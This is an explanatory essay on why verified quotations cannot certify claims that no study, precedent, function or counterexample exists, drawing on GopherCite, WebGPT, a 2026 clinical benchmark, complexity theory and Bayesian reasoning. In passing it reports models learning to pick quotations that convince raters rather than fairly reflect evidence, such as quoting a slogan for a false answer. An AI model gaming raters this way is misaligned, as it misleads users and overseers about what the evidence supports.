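# Claims that nothing exists: why quotations cannot certify an absence, and what can stand in for them

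## Claims that something does not exist, and what a verified quotation proves

A negative existential claim, or absence claim, states that nothing of a given kind exists within some domain. Examples are "No trial has tested this drug in pregnant women" and "The library has no function for that". Lawyers, patent examiners and reviewers of medical literature have long made such claims. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI research assistants, now make them too, often in reply to simple questions such as "Has anyone studied this?"

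An absence claim has the form ¬∃*x* ∈ *D* : *P*(*x*), meaning that no member of the domain *D* fits the description *P*. One member that does fit is enough to refute it. Such an item is called a witness, because inspecting it alone settles that something of the given kind exists. Four examples cover most of what users ask about.

| Absence claim | Domain | A witness against it |
|---|---|---|
| No study: "no trial has tested this drug in pregnant women" | every trial anyone has run, published or not | one trial report |
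| No precedent: "no appeal court has enforced a clause like this" | the decisions of the courts in question | one judgment |
| No function: "this library cannot merge overlapping intervals" | the functions in one version of the library | one function that does it |
| No counterexample: "nothing violates this conjecture" | every object the conjecture covers, often infinitely many | one object that violates it |

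The domains differ a good deal. One version of a software library is a finite set of files, and a program can list its functions in a second. Nobody has a list of every trial ever run. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but a mathematician can sometimes prove something about all of them.

Two other kinds of negative sentence can be mistaken for absence claims. One is a null result. If investigators gave the drug to 400 pregnant women and saw no benefit, their paper is evidence against the claim that no trial has tested the drug. People say "there is no evidence that it works" both when a trial has found no benefit and when no trial has been done, but someone deciding whether to fund a trial needs to know which is true. The other is a negative fact that a source can state directly, such as "the drug is not approved". The regulator grants approvals, so a statement on its own page settles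 the matter whether the answer is yes or no. No publisher or database owner has that kind of authority over what every researcher has or has not tried.

### Why developers attach quotations to answers

Developers tune language models by having raters compare pairs of answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer. This works badly when raters cannot tell a true answer from a fluent false one. A rater with no medical training usually cannot tell whether a sentence about statins is right, but she can judge whether a passage shown beside it supports it. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave this reason in *WebGPT* for making a model collect references. They argued that judging how well sources support a claim is much easier than judging the accuracy of an arbitrary claim, and that raters who follow a clear procedure agree with one another more often. The same passage later helps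 the user, who is in much the same position as the rater.

A verified quotation is a passage that accompanies an AI answer and that a machine has checked appears word for word in the named source. It is one kind of what computer scientists call a certificate, which is something a checker can inspect to settle a claim with far less effort than redoing the work. The standard example is a witness, such as the one relevant trial, which may take a week to find but has an abstract that can be read in a minute.

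A verified quotation proves only that the quoted words appear in the source. The machine checks this, and the human reader judges whether the words support the answer. Neither has checked whether the source is true.

### GopherCite and WebGPT

The term "verified quotes" comes from DeepMind's *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), which describes GopherCite, a version of the 280-billion-parameter Gopher model that answers a question and quotes a passage in support. The system sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search, takes up to ten of the resulting pages, and shows the model as much of one page as will fit. The model writes an answer, the document's title and a passage from the document, as one string with markers between the parts. While the model writes the passage, the software permits only text that matches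 the document exactly, so it cannot misquote. The system repeats this across the pages until it has a batch of candidates (64 in one of the main tests, 16 in the other), and a second model, trained to predict raters' preferences, picks the one the user sees.

GopherCite writes its answer before it produces the passage, which is there for the reader to check. Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the passage was the reason for the answer.

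Raters saw each answer with its supporting passage and the title of the source document. The instructions warned them that the answers came from an untrustworthy model, told them to use nothing outside the app, and asked them to assume that Wikipedia, the source of the passages in that task, was always correct. Raters could mark each answer as "plausible", "supported", both or neither. "Plausible" meant that the answer would be a reasonable reply in conversation. For "supported", the instructions said: "The evidence must be sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true." Raters who needed any further information to be convinced were to leave that box empty. They then chose the better of two answers, and 33,242 of these comparisons were used to train the model that picks between answers.

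Raters found the best version's answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on 115 short factual questions that people had typed into Google. Answers and paragraphs chosen by human annotators scored 83.5% on the same questions. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, the best figure was 67%. When the system replied "I don't know" to the roughly one-third of questions on which its candidate answers scored worst, the figures for the remaining questions rose to about 90% for the Google set and 80% for the Reddit set. Correct answers paired with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article scored only 3.5%, which shows that the raters were checking whether the evidence supported the answer.

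WebGPT, which OpenAI had published three months earlier, achieved a similar result by a different method. Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser with a few commands, including one for quoting. When the model used that command, the software looked for the text on the open page and, if it was there, stored the extract with the page's title and domain. Raters didn't have to research the facts themselves; they judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. They preferred the best model's answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time. Other raters, who saw the model's answers without references, preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. The design also included a rule that bears on absence: the model wrote an answer only if it had collected at least one reference, so a browsing session that found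 nothing to quote ended without an answer.

Nakano and colleagues warned that their own procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, whether or not these reflect the evidence fairly. Menick and colleagues measured a related failure on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative, about the same as plain Gopher without quotations (21.2%).

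In their diagnosis of that example, a true answer has no passage to quote unless somebody has published a page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow. GopherCite did well on the question of how much of the brain people use, because articles debunking the ten-per-cent myth exist and the model could quote one. So a system of this kind can support a negative answer when someone has written the negative down. Menick and colleagues listed "No US President was ever an AI researcher" among the claims that are hard to support with a short quotation, since a straightforward approach would need the occupations of every president. That claim covers only a few dozen people, which makes it about as easy as absence claims get, and a single quotation still cannot support it.

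### Quotations in clinical answers, 2026

Gopher is an old model, and newer ones may not have the same difficulties. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen language models from six vendors on medical questions. A language model wrote the 222 questions from 74 subsections of four American clinical guidelines, on cardiovascular prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The questions cover facts, patient cases and how to talk a decision through with a patient. A single model chose the relevant guideline sections for every question in advance, and all fourteen answered from that selection, so differences in searching could not affect the comparison. The prompt asked for two or three sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each clinical claim.

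Scoring had three stages, each applied only to what passed the one before. A filter picked out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim. A program then checked whether each claim had a quotation and whether the quoted words occur in the cited section, allowing for some differences in formatting and for a marked ellipsis. Finally, another language model read the question, the claim and the quotation, and judged whether the quotation supported every point of the claim. The table shows six of the fourteen models. Its last column also counts the claims for which a further search of the same guideline sections found the missing support.

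| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims their quotations fully support | With missing evidence recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Copying quotations accurately is nearly a solved problem. With only a prompt and no special training, eleven of the fourteen models attached a verbatim quotation to more than 90% of their claims. The quotations support the claims less reliably, typically because a claim contains a detail that its quotation lacks. For instance, Claude-opus-5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation included the drug and the dose, not the week.

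The exact percentages depend on the judging model and the prompt. Two authors labelled 70 cases by hand and agreed with the judging model on about nine in ten, but a stricter judging model lowered gpt-5.4's support rate among quoted claims from 76.9% to 64.1%. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for a quotation that supports every point, support rose by 11.3 percentage points on average. Most of the missing evidence was in sections the models had read, so the gap seems to come more from quoting too little than from inventing claims.

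For absence claims the design of the test is more telling than its scores. The questions came from subsections that answer them, so the guidelines always held something to quote. The prompt did supply a sentence for the opposite case, in which the model reports that it could not find guidance in the loaded guidelines. That sentence is an absence claim, and a carefully limited one. The filter discards it before scoring, on the ground that reporting the absence of an answer is not a claim. For a study of quoting this is a reasonable decision, since no quotation could accompany the sentence, but it leaves the best current measurement of verified quotations with nothing to report about absences. (Benchmarks that do grade such answers have problems of their own.)

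### What a rater sees when the answer is "none"

A GopherCite rater might be asked to check an answer to the question of whether any trial has tested a certain drug in pregnant women. The answer is "Yes, one has", supported by a sentence from the trial's abstract saying that the investigators randomly assigned 212 pregnant women to the drug or a placebo. The rater ticks "supported". Unless the trial was fraudulent or misreported, no later publication can make that answer wrong.

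If the blue box reads "No trial has tested this", the grey box may be empty because the model has found no passage to put there. GopherCite's format always requires a passage, and its fallback, "I don't know", describes the system rather than the trials. The grey box may instead hold a related fact, such as that a large trial excluded pregnant women. That passage is genuine and on topic, but it supports only a claim about one trial. A tired rater may still mark the original claim as supported, though a strict one would not.

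The best passage the model could quote comes from a 2021 review article, which reports finding no trials in pregnant women. If the rater follows the instruction to treat the source as correct, she will probably tick "supported". But the passage supports only the claim that certain reviewers searched certain places up to a certain date and found nothing. If a trial appeared in 2023, the quotation would still match its source word for word and pass the machine check. The absence claim now comes from the reviewers instead of the model, and the rater is no more able to check them than she was to check the model.

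That may still be useful, since a careful review is better evidence than a chatbot's word. But it does not certify the claim as the trial abstract did, and a short argument shows that no quoted sample of a collection can certify an absence unless something else establishes that nothing relevant lies outside the sample. Training on raters' ticks makes the problem worse if it teaches a model to fill the grey box with whatever looks close enough, the pressure Menick and colleagues identified in the Red Bull case.

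Users ask AI systems whether a study, precedent, function or counterexample exists, and often the true answer is no. Users who can't repeat the search need good reason to believe that answer. The system could state exactly which collection it searched, use a complete list to prove that the item is absent, provide a log of its queries, or have its answer checked by a second searcher who is rewarded for finding the item. The questions for each method are how much it would establish, what the user would still have to take on trust, and how a system could appear to follow it without having done the work.

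## Why a presence has a short proof and an absence does not

An AI system reports that no trial in a register tested a drug in pregnant women. It attaches 999 verified quotations, each from a different trial report and each showing that the trial enrolled only men. If the register holds a thousandth report, that trial may have enrolled pregnant women, and all 999 quotations would still be accurate. A reader who has only the quotations can't tell whether such a report exists.

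The same argument applies to any domain and any set of true quotations that leaves at least one item unquoted. If no item fits the description, we can imagine changing one of the unquoted items so that it does. Every quotation still matches its source, so a reader who accepted the absence claim on that evidence before the change would also accept it afterwards, when it is false. The argument does not work against a claim that something exists. Once a quotation shows that one trial enrolled pregnant women, the claim that such a trial exists is true whatever the other reports contain.

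The argument depends on each quotation describing only the item it comes from, but some sentences also cover unquoted items. If the register's front page states that it holds 999 reports, the quotations cover every report and the absence follows. That sentence is a completeness statement, which asserts that a list or source contains every item in its declared scope (the collection, date, version and matching rule that limit the claim). Other sentences cover unquoted items less obviously. For example, "chemists first made this compound last month" rules out most conceivable trials of it. So quotations that leave part of the domain unquoted can establish an absence only if at least one of them is about the whole domain.

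A completeness statement is also an absence claim, since it means that no item in scope is missing from the list. Quoting it proves only that somebody wrote it, and whether to believe it depends on who did. The operator of a register decides what goes in and can count the entries, so the operator's statement about the register is good evidence.

### A review that found no trials

Suppose again that an AI system supports "No trial has tested this" by quoting a 2021 review that found no trials in pregnant women. The quoted sentence is about the whole literature, as the argument above requires. But it is testimony, so the reader has to ask whether the reviewers' search would have found a trial if one existed.

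Suppose the reviewers searched two databases up to June 2020 for reports in English, using the drug's generic name. They would have missed a trial published in Portuguese, or one whose abstract gives only the brand name. Their statement that they had identified no trials would still be true. The mistake is to turn "we identified none" into "there are none". A guideline committee may do that when it cites the review, and an AI system may then quote the guideline. The machine check passes because the quoted words are in the guideline, even though the committee left out the databases and the date. A longer quotation that includes them is much more useful than the bare conclusion, because the reader can see where the reviewers did not look.

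When a review reports that a trial exists, it names the trial, so a doubtful reader can open the trial report and no longer has to rely on the reviewers. A reader who doubts a review's statement that it found no trials has no such report to open and would have to repeat the search.

### One record or all of them

Computer scientists model this difference exactly, using *n* records, each marked 1 if it fits the description and 0 if it doesn't. The function OR is 1 if at least one record is a 1, and 0 otherwise. A certificate is a set of records that fixes the function's value whatever the remaining records contain. The certificate complexity is the worst-case size of the smallest certificate.

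A single record containing a 1 is enough to prove that the OR is 1, but a certificate that the OR is 0 must contain all *n* records. If it left one out, a collection with a 1 in that place and 0 everywhere else would match every record in the certificate, yet its OR would be 1. This is the unquoted-part argument again. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, and better language models will not remove the need for all *n* records.

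Reading at random does not help much either. If exactly one of *n* records fits and a searcher reads *k* of them, she finds it with probability *k*/*n*. After reading 50,000 reports in a register of 100,000, she would still miss a lone trial half the time. To find it 95% of the time, she has to read 95% of the register. Choosing each record in the light of the previous ones makes no difference, since until she finds the trial, she learns only that each record doesn't match. The odds improve quickly when there are several trials to find. With five, she would miss all of them only about 3% of the time after reading half the register. But the question "Has anyone ever studied this?" is often about a topic that might have one study or none.

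In practice, searchers query an index instead of reading records at random, so they can skip nearly all of the records. The index gets around the bound by supplying the information that none of the unread records contains the search terms. That is another completeness statement, and it is only as good as the indexing and the choice of terms.

Even with clever questioning, a reader cannot efficiently check arbitrary computations that an AI system performs on a large body of outside data, according to earlier results cited in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies a weak checker who wants to verify a powerful model's answer while looking up very little of the data, which may be as large as the web. Its method works for computations it calls robust, in which the output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the looked-up answers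 changes. The model commits to all the looked-up answers it used, and the checker samples some of them. A wrong output would require more than a fraction ε of them to be false, so a sample of roughly 1/ε has a good chance of including a false one. In an experiment with an image classifier as the source of the answers, the checker made a median of about 76 queries, while evaluating the largest computation directly would have taken some 67 million.

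"Most trials in this register excluded pregnant women" is a robust claim if 90% of them did, since two-fifths of the records would have to change to make it false. An absence claim becomes false when a single record changes, so ε has to be smaller than 1/*n*. That makes 1/ε larger than *n*, and a checker using the method of Guan and colleagues would be back to reading practically everything.

### Formulas that nothing satisfies

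In the OR model the records have nothing to do with one another, so learning about one reveals nothing about the next. Mathematical objects are often related, and then one step of reasoning can dispose of a great many at once. The standard example is a formula built from variables that are either true or false:

(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *y*) and (*x* or not *y*)

Each bracket is a clause, and an assignment of values satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. Setting both variables to true satisfies this formula. Anyone can confirm this in a few seconds, so the assignment is a witness that a satisfying assignment exists. If we add a fourth clause, (not *x* or not *y*), no assignment satisfies the longer formula. This is easy to check because two variables have only four possible assignments.

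| *x* | *y* | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | not *x* or not *y* |
| true | false | not *x* or *y* |
| false | true | *x* or not *y* |
| false | false | *x* or *y* |

Checking every row of this table is equivalent to reading every record. The table has four rows for two variables and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. A shorter proof uses a step that logicians call resolution. The clauses (*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *y*) together force *y* to be true, because whichever value *x* has, one of them can be satisfied only if *y* is true. By the same reasoning, (*x* or not *y*) and (not *x* or not *y*) force *y* to be false. Since *y* cannot be both true and false, no assignment works. If a formula with a hundred variables contained these four clauses, the same three steps would rule out all 10³⁰ assignments. An absence can therefore have a short proof if the domain has enough structure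 for the proof to use.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that is short and quick to check. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is one such problem. coNP is the class in which every "no" answer has such a certificate. Deciding whether a formula is *un*satisfiable is in coNP, because one satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. It is not known whether every unsatisfiable formula also has a short refutation, meaning one whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. If a single proof system has short refutations for all unsatisfiable formulas, then NP equals coNP.

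Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve efficiently, differs from NP. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could decide satisfiability, a record of its run would prove either answer, and NP would equal coNP. Researchers have shown that refutations must be very long in particular proof systems, including resolution, but a stronger system might have short refutations of the same formulas. The claim in this section's heading is therefore a theorem for unrelated records but still a conjecture for formulas in general.

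Proving an absence can take far more computation than checking a presence, even when the proof succeeds. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour 855,597 units long, which anyone with the data could check by adding up the distances. By June researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units. Closing the remaining gap of 69 units, and so proving that no shorter tour existed, took them until May 2004, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor. The June result was a partial certificate, meaning evidence that narrows an absence claim without settling it. It showed that any better route could save less than a hundredth of one per cent.

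### The exponential time hypothesis

Trying every assignment to find out that a formula with *n* variables has no satisfying one takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula with at most three variables per clause is satisfiable. According to ETH, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(ε*n*) steps. Under ETH, faster algorithms might shrink the exponent by a constant factor, but not indefinitely.

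ETH is itself an absence claim, and a witness against it would be an algorithm. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had one. According to Enter.co, OpenAI told reporters that its model had found the proof on 16 October and that it had checked the proof the next day with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical deductions. The published algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with a fixed maximum clause length. Its running time is 2 raised to a constant multiple of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), apart from a polynomial factor. That exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of *n*, which ETH rules out.

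Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of the algorithm with three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. The rules share switch 2, so one cannot count the settings for each rule separately and multiply. The algorithm gets round this by replacing switch 2, in the second rule only, with a blend: (1 − *T*) times switch 2 plus *T* times switch 3. The count then becomes a quantity that varies with *T*, in this case 5 − 2*T*. When *T* is 1 the second rule no longer involves switch 2, the puzzle falls into two independent parts with three good settings and one, and their product is 3. The slope at that point is −2. A line that has height 3 at *T* = 1 and slope −2 has height 5 at *T* = 0, where the puzzle is the original one. For an unsatisfiable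 formula the same procedure would arrive at 0. (OpenAI's fastest version combines tables of numbers along a network instead.)

Impagliazzo and Paturi are now helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. Paturi told AFP that a company's announcement "cannot substitute for the community's assessment" (The Standard, 2026). All three have said that taking part does not mean certifying the result. The University of California San Diego described the review on 19 November. Eurasia Review, whose account covers events up to 25 November, still treats both results as claims.

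Many specialists already treat the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) as refuted. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. He added that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker running time than the paper, and that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) starts from the refutation. Given a machine-checked version and shorter arguments from people outside the companies, an error that would invalidate the refutation seems unlikely, though the reviewers have yet to report.

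If the algorithm is correct, it can prove that no satisfying assignment exists as quickly as it can find out that one does, because it reaches a count of zero the same way as any other count. A complete record of the run would also be a refutation, so every unsatisfiable formula of this type would have a refutation of subexponential length. But the record would still be longer than any fixed power of *n* once *n* is large enough, so it would not settle whether NP equals coNP. The record would also be of little use as a certificate, because checking it line by line would take about as long as running the algorithm again.

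In practice nobody will refute a formula faster because of it. If the unstated constant in the exponent were 1, a formula with a million variables would still need about 2^706,000 steps. Dias and Lima calculate that with a constant of 2 the general bound beats trying every assignment only beyond about 10³² variables, and with a constant of 3 only beyond 10¹²⁶. They also calculate that the proof of the sharper version, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, guarantees no gain until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) similarly finds that, within its simplified cost model, no algorithm of the same type as Anthropic's gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

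Researchers had used ETH to show that many other problems take a long time to solve. Brunner and colleagues prove that much of this work still holds under an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out only algorithms whose exponent is the formula's length raised to some power below 1, such as its square root, and the new algorithms are much slower than that. Fortnow adds that they don't help with problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating a tour problem into 3-SAT increases the number of variables too much.

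### Hard to check and hard to find

"No trial has tested this" and "this formula is unsatisfiable" are hard to prove for largely different reasons. A formula with a hundred variables completely fixes the set of assignments to check. Anybody can write down any one of them and test it immediately, but there are about 10³⁰. The trials of a given drug may number only a few dozen, and a doctor could read all their abstracts in an afternoon, but she would first have to find them all.

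| | Records in a closed database | Assignments to a formula | Trials of a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a complete list? | yes, the database | yes, the formula determines it | no |
| How many items? | thousands or millions | 2ⁿ for *n* variables | often few, but nobody knows |
| Cost of checking one | small | small | small, for someone who has the report |
| What makes an absence hard to prove | the reading | the number, unless there is a short refutation | getting hold of the items |

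Some trial reports are behind a paywall or in a language the searcher doesn't read, and some sponsors never publish. Faster computation would fix none of this. If somebody proved that P equals NP with an algorithm that ran well on a laptop, engineers could settle enormous formulas quickly, but searchers still couldn't read an unpublished trial. A law that forced every sponsor to enter every trial in one public register would help without any advance in the theory of computation, because it would move drug trials into the left-hand column of the table, where a machine can read all the records.

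Users also ask whether a library function, a mathematical counterexample or a legal precedent exists. The library function is like the closed database, and the counterexample is like the formula. The precedent falls between the database and the drug trials, because appeal courts publish many but not all of their decisions.

The records a searcher cannot reach may also differ from the ones she can. The *k*/*n* rule assumes that she reads a random selection. If sponsors are more likely to hold back trials with embarrassing results, reading 95% of what they published does not give her a 95% chance of finding a particular trial, so a failed search is harder to weigh than the rule suggests.

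### Popper's asymmetry and the Jacobian conjecture

Karl Popper built a philosophy of science on the same asymmetry. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, he considered universal statements, such as "all ravens are black", which apply to all places and times. No number of black ravens verifies this statement, but one white raven refutes it. The same bird verifies "there is a white raven", which no failed search can refute because nobody can search the whole world. Popper observed that one can restate a law of nature as a denial that something exists. The conservation of energy, for instance, becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine". An absence claim is thus a universal statement in different words. Popper considered it a merit of such statements that they rule something out and can therefore be refuted.

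Popper treated statements about a limited group separately. "No human being now alive is taller than eight feet" looks like a law, but in principle one could replace it with a long list of statements about individual people and check them all. "No trial in this register, as of 1 March, enrolled pregnant women" is the same kind of statement. "No trial has ever enrolled pregnant women" is not quite a law either, because the number of trials is finite, but a reader without a list of them is no better able to verify it than a law.

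Popper's comparison with laws can also make absence claims look better supported than they are. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines not only because nobody has built one, but also because a well-tested theory rules them out. No theory rules out a small trial at a hospital in Porto in 2019. An absence claim without such a theory behind it rests entirely on the search.

Even in mathematics, one line of algebra can refute a claim of absence that experts have believed for decades. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put into its present form in 1939, concerns functions that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function never folds or crushes space locally, and the conjecture was that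 another polynomial function can then always undo it. In other words, there is no polynomial function with a constant non-zero determinant that another polynomial function cannot undo. Stephen Smale included the conjecture in his 1998 list of the most important problems for the coming century.

On 20 July 2026, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) relates, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard posted a counterexample on X that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. It takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and returns three others:

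- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A page of calculus confirms that the determinant is −2 at every point. Arithmetic alone shows that the function is irreversible, because it sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to the same point, (0, 2, 0). Several independent mathematicians soon verified the result without needing to know how the model had found the function or how many others it had tried.

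The algorithms against ETH are also witnesses, but they are harder to check. To accept one, a reader must be convinced that the algorithm always counts correctly and always finishes in time, and both are universal statements. OpenAI's argument for them runs to about sixty pages. A proof that something does not exist can be far longer. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that a certain function has no zeros off a particular line, apart from some well-understood ones. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof that Alpöge released in November was 17 million lines of Lean code, which other software then had to check. thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since cut it to 76,000 lines.

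Alpöge's function refutes the Jacobian conjecture in every dimension from three up, because one can add coordinates that the function leaves unchanged. It doesn't settle the two-dimensional case, which was still open in July. Nobody had found a counterexample or proved that none exists.

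## How much a failed search tells you

For decades mathematicians looked for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture without finding one. Their failure was evidence for the conjecture, because they were certain to fail if it was true and might have succeeded if it was false. That evidence was misleading, since a counterexample was found in July 2026. The strength of such evidence depends mainly on the search sensitivity, the probability that a search finds the item if it exists.

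### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" just because it found no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Many such trials are too small to detect a difference that matters. One trial compared the drug octreotide with an injection treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation suggested that the investigators needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. This gave them only a 5% chance of a significant result, even if one treatment was better by the margin they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in the cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

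At the usual threshold, a comparison of two identical treatments also gives a significant result about 5% of the time. So these investigators were about as likely to report "no significant difference" if one treatment was better as if neither was, and that report alone is almost no evidence about which is true.

Counting such reports doesn't help either. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, of which only five found a significant effect. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant results for the long delay before doctors appreciated the value of streptokinase, the main drug in those trials.

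These are null results rather than failed searches for a document, but the same reasoning applies to both. A trial's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real effect, and a search's sensitivity is the equivalent probability that it finds a document that exists.

Several philosophers think the slogan is false as it stands. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of a cabin in the snow. Bear tracks outside would be evidence that a bear had visited, because tracks are more likely if a bear came than if none did. Clean snow is therefore more likely if no bear came, so anyone who looks and sees no tracks should think a visit less likely than before. This holds for any starting probability short of certainty.

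Stephens says that a lack of tracks is evidence that no bear came only if the owner of the cabin looks, since someone who stays in bed sees no tracks either way. The owner also has to take account of everything he knows. If a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying with him, clean snow is not evidence that no bear came. An AI system that answers without searching is like the owner who stays in bed, and a sponsor that withholds its trial reports is like the friend.

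The argument gives the direction in which belief should move but, as Stephens says, not how far. In a 2009 paper the philosopher Elliott Sober examined the same problem using the example of fossils. Palaeontologists' failure to find an animal intermediate between two species counts against common ancestry, but very little if few animals of that kind fossilised and people have dug up few of the fossils. So Stephens is right that a genuine search that finds nothing is always some evidence of absence, though it may be almost none, as Altman and Bland rightly say.

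### Arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks have long listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. In one version, somebody concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it true. Douglas Walton, who wrote about these arguments for more than thirty years, held that they can be reasonable with a further premise: if the claim were true, we would have evidence of it. His example was the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle. If the timetable doesn't list Hatfield, a passenger can conclude that the train doesn't stop there. The further premise here is a completeness statement, that the timetable lists every stop.

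Walton also counted a different kind of reasoning as an argument from ignorance. If you don't know that a gun is unloaded, he wrote, you should assume it is loaded. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, objects that this is advice about how to act and gives no reason to believe the gun is loaded. The distinction is useful when a doctor's assistant finds no report that two drugs interact. The doctor may reasonably think an interaction unlikely and still monitor the patient, because an interaction would do serious harm.

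Hinton also points out that John Locke, who introduced the Latin name *argumentum ad ignorantiam* in 1690, meant something else by it. Locke described a debater who demands that his opponent either accept his proof or produce a better one. An AI system does much the same if it reports that no trial exists and challenges the user to name one. The user's failure to name a trial adds little evidence that none exists, since she asked because she didn't know.

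A related dispute concerns the saying that you can't prove a negative. The journalist Standage (2011), in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, defended it against people who demand proof that a technology does no harm. One can only look for harm again in a different way, he argued. The philosopher Steven Hales (2005), in *You Can Prove a Negative*, had already called the saying flatly wrong. He offered this proof that unicorns never existed:

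1. If unicorns had existed, there would be evidence in the fossil record.
2. There is no such evidence.
3. Therefore unicorns never existed.

The conclusion follows, and the first premise is the one Walton required. Hales replies to critics who doubt the premises that they could do the same with any argument. He adds that people who reject negative conclusions as uncertain should also reject most positive ones, since those too rest on induction from what we have observed so far.

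Hales is right that negative conclusions are not uncertain in any special way. But he overlooks that they need a different kind of support from positive ones. One live unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, without the premise about fossils that the argument against them needs. His example of a positive conclusion that turned out false, "all swans are white", is an absence claim in Popper's sense, because it means that there are no non-white swans.

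The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn replaced Walton's premise with a probability. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), they argued that the textbook fallacies are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. In a follow-up, *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (2005), Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir made the argument's strength depend on three numbers: the prior probability that the claim is true, the test's sensitivity, and its selectivity, which is the probability of a negative result when the claim is false. On this account, failing to detect ghosts is weak evidence that none exist, because we doubt that our tests could detect one.

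Completeness is a matter of degree. Hahn and colleagues imagine the organiser of a staff picnic telling you that Smith hasn't said he is not coming. If nobody has replied to the invitation, you have learned nothing about Smith. If everybody has replied, he must be coming. Between these extremes, your confidence that he is coming should rise with the share of people who have replied.

In an experiment, 72 students judged conclusions drawn from a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a railway timetable. For all four, they found it less convincing to conclude that something didn't exist because the source didn't mention it than to conclude that it existed because the source said so. How much less convincing depended on the source. People therefore seem to have some sense of how complete a source is when they know what kind of source it is. A user who reads "I found no trials"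 in a chat window usually knows much less about what was searched.

### From prior and sensitivity to a probability

Suppose doctors ask an AI system 1,000 questions of the form "Has any trial tested this?", and a trial exists for half of them. The system's search sensitivity is 90%, so it finds a trial for 450 of the 500 questions that have one and misses the other 50. For the remaining 500, it correctly finds nothing. It therefore reports "nothing found" 550 times, and 50 of those reports, about 9%, are false absences.

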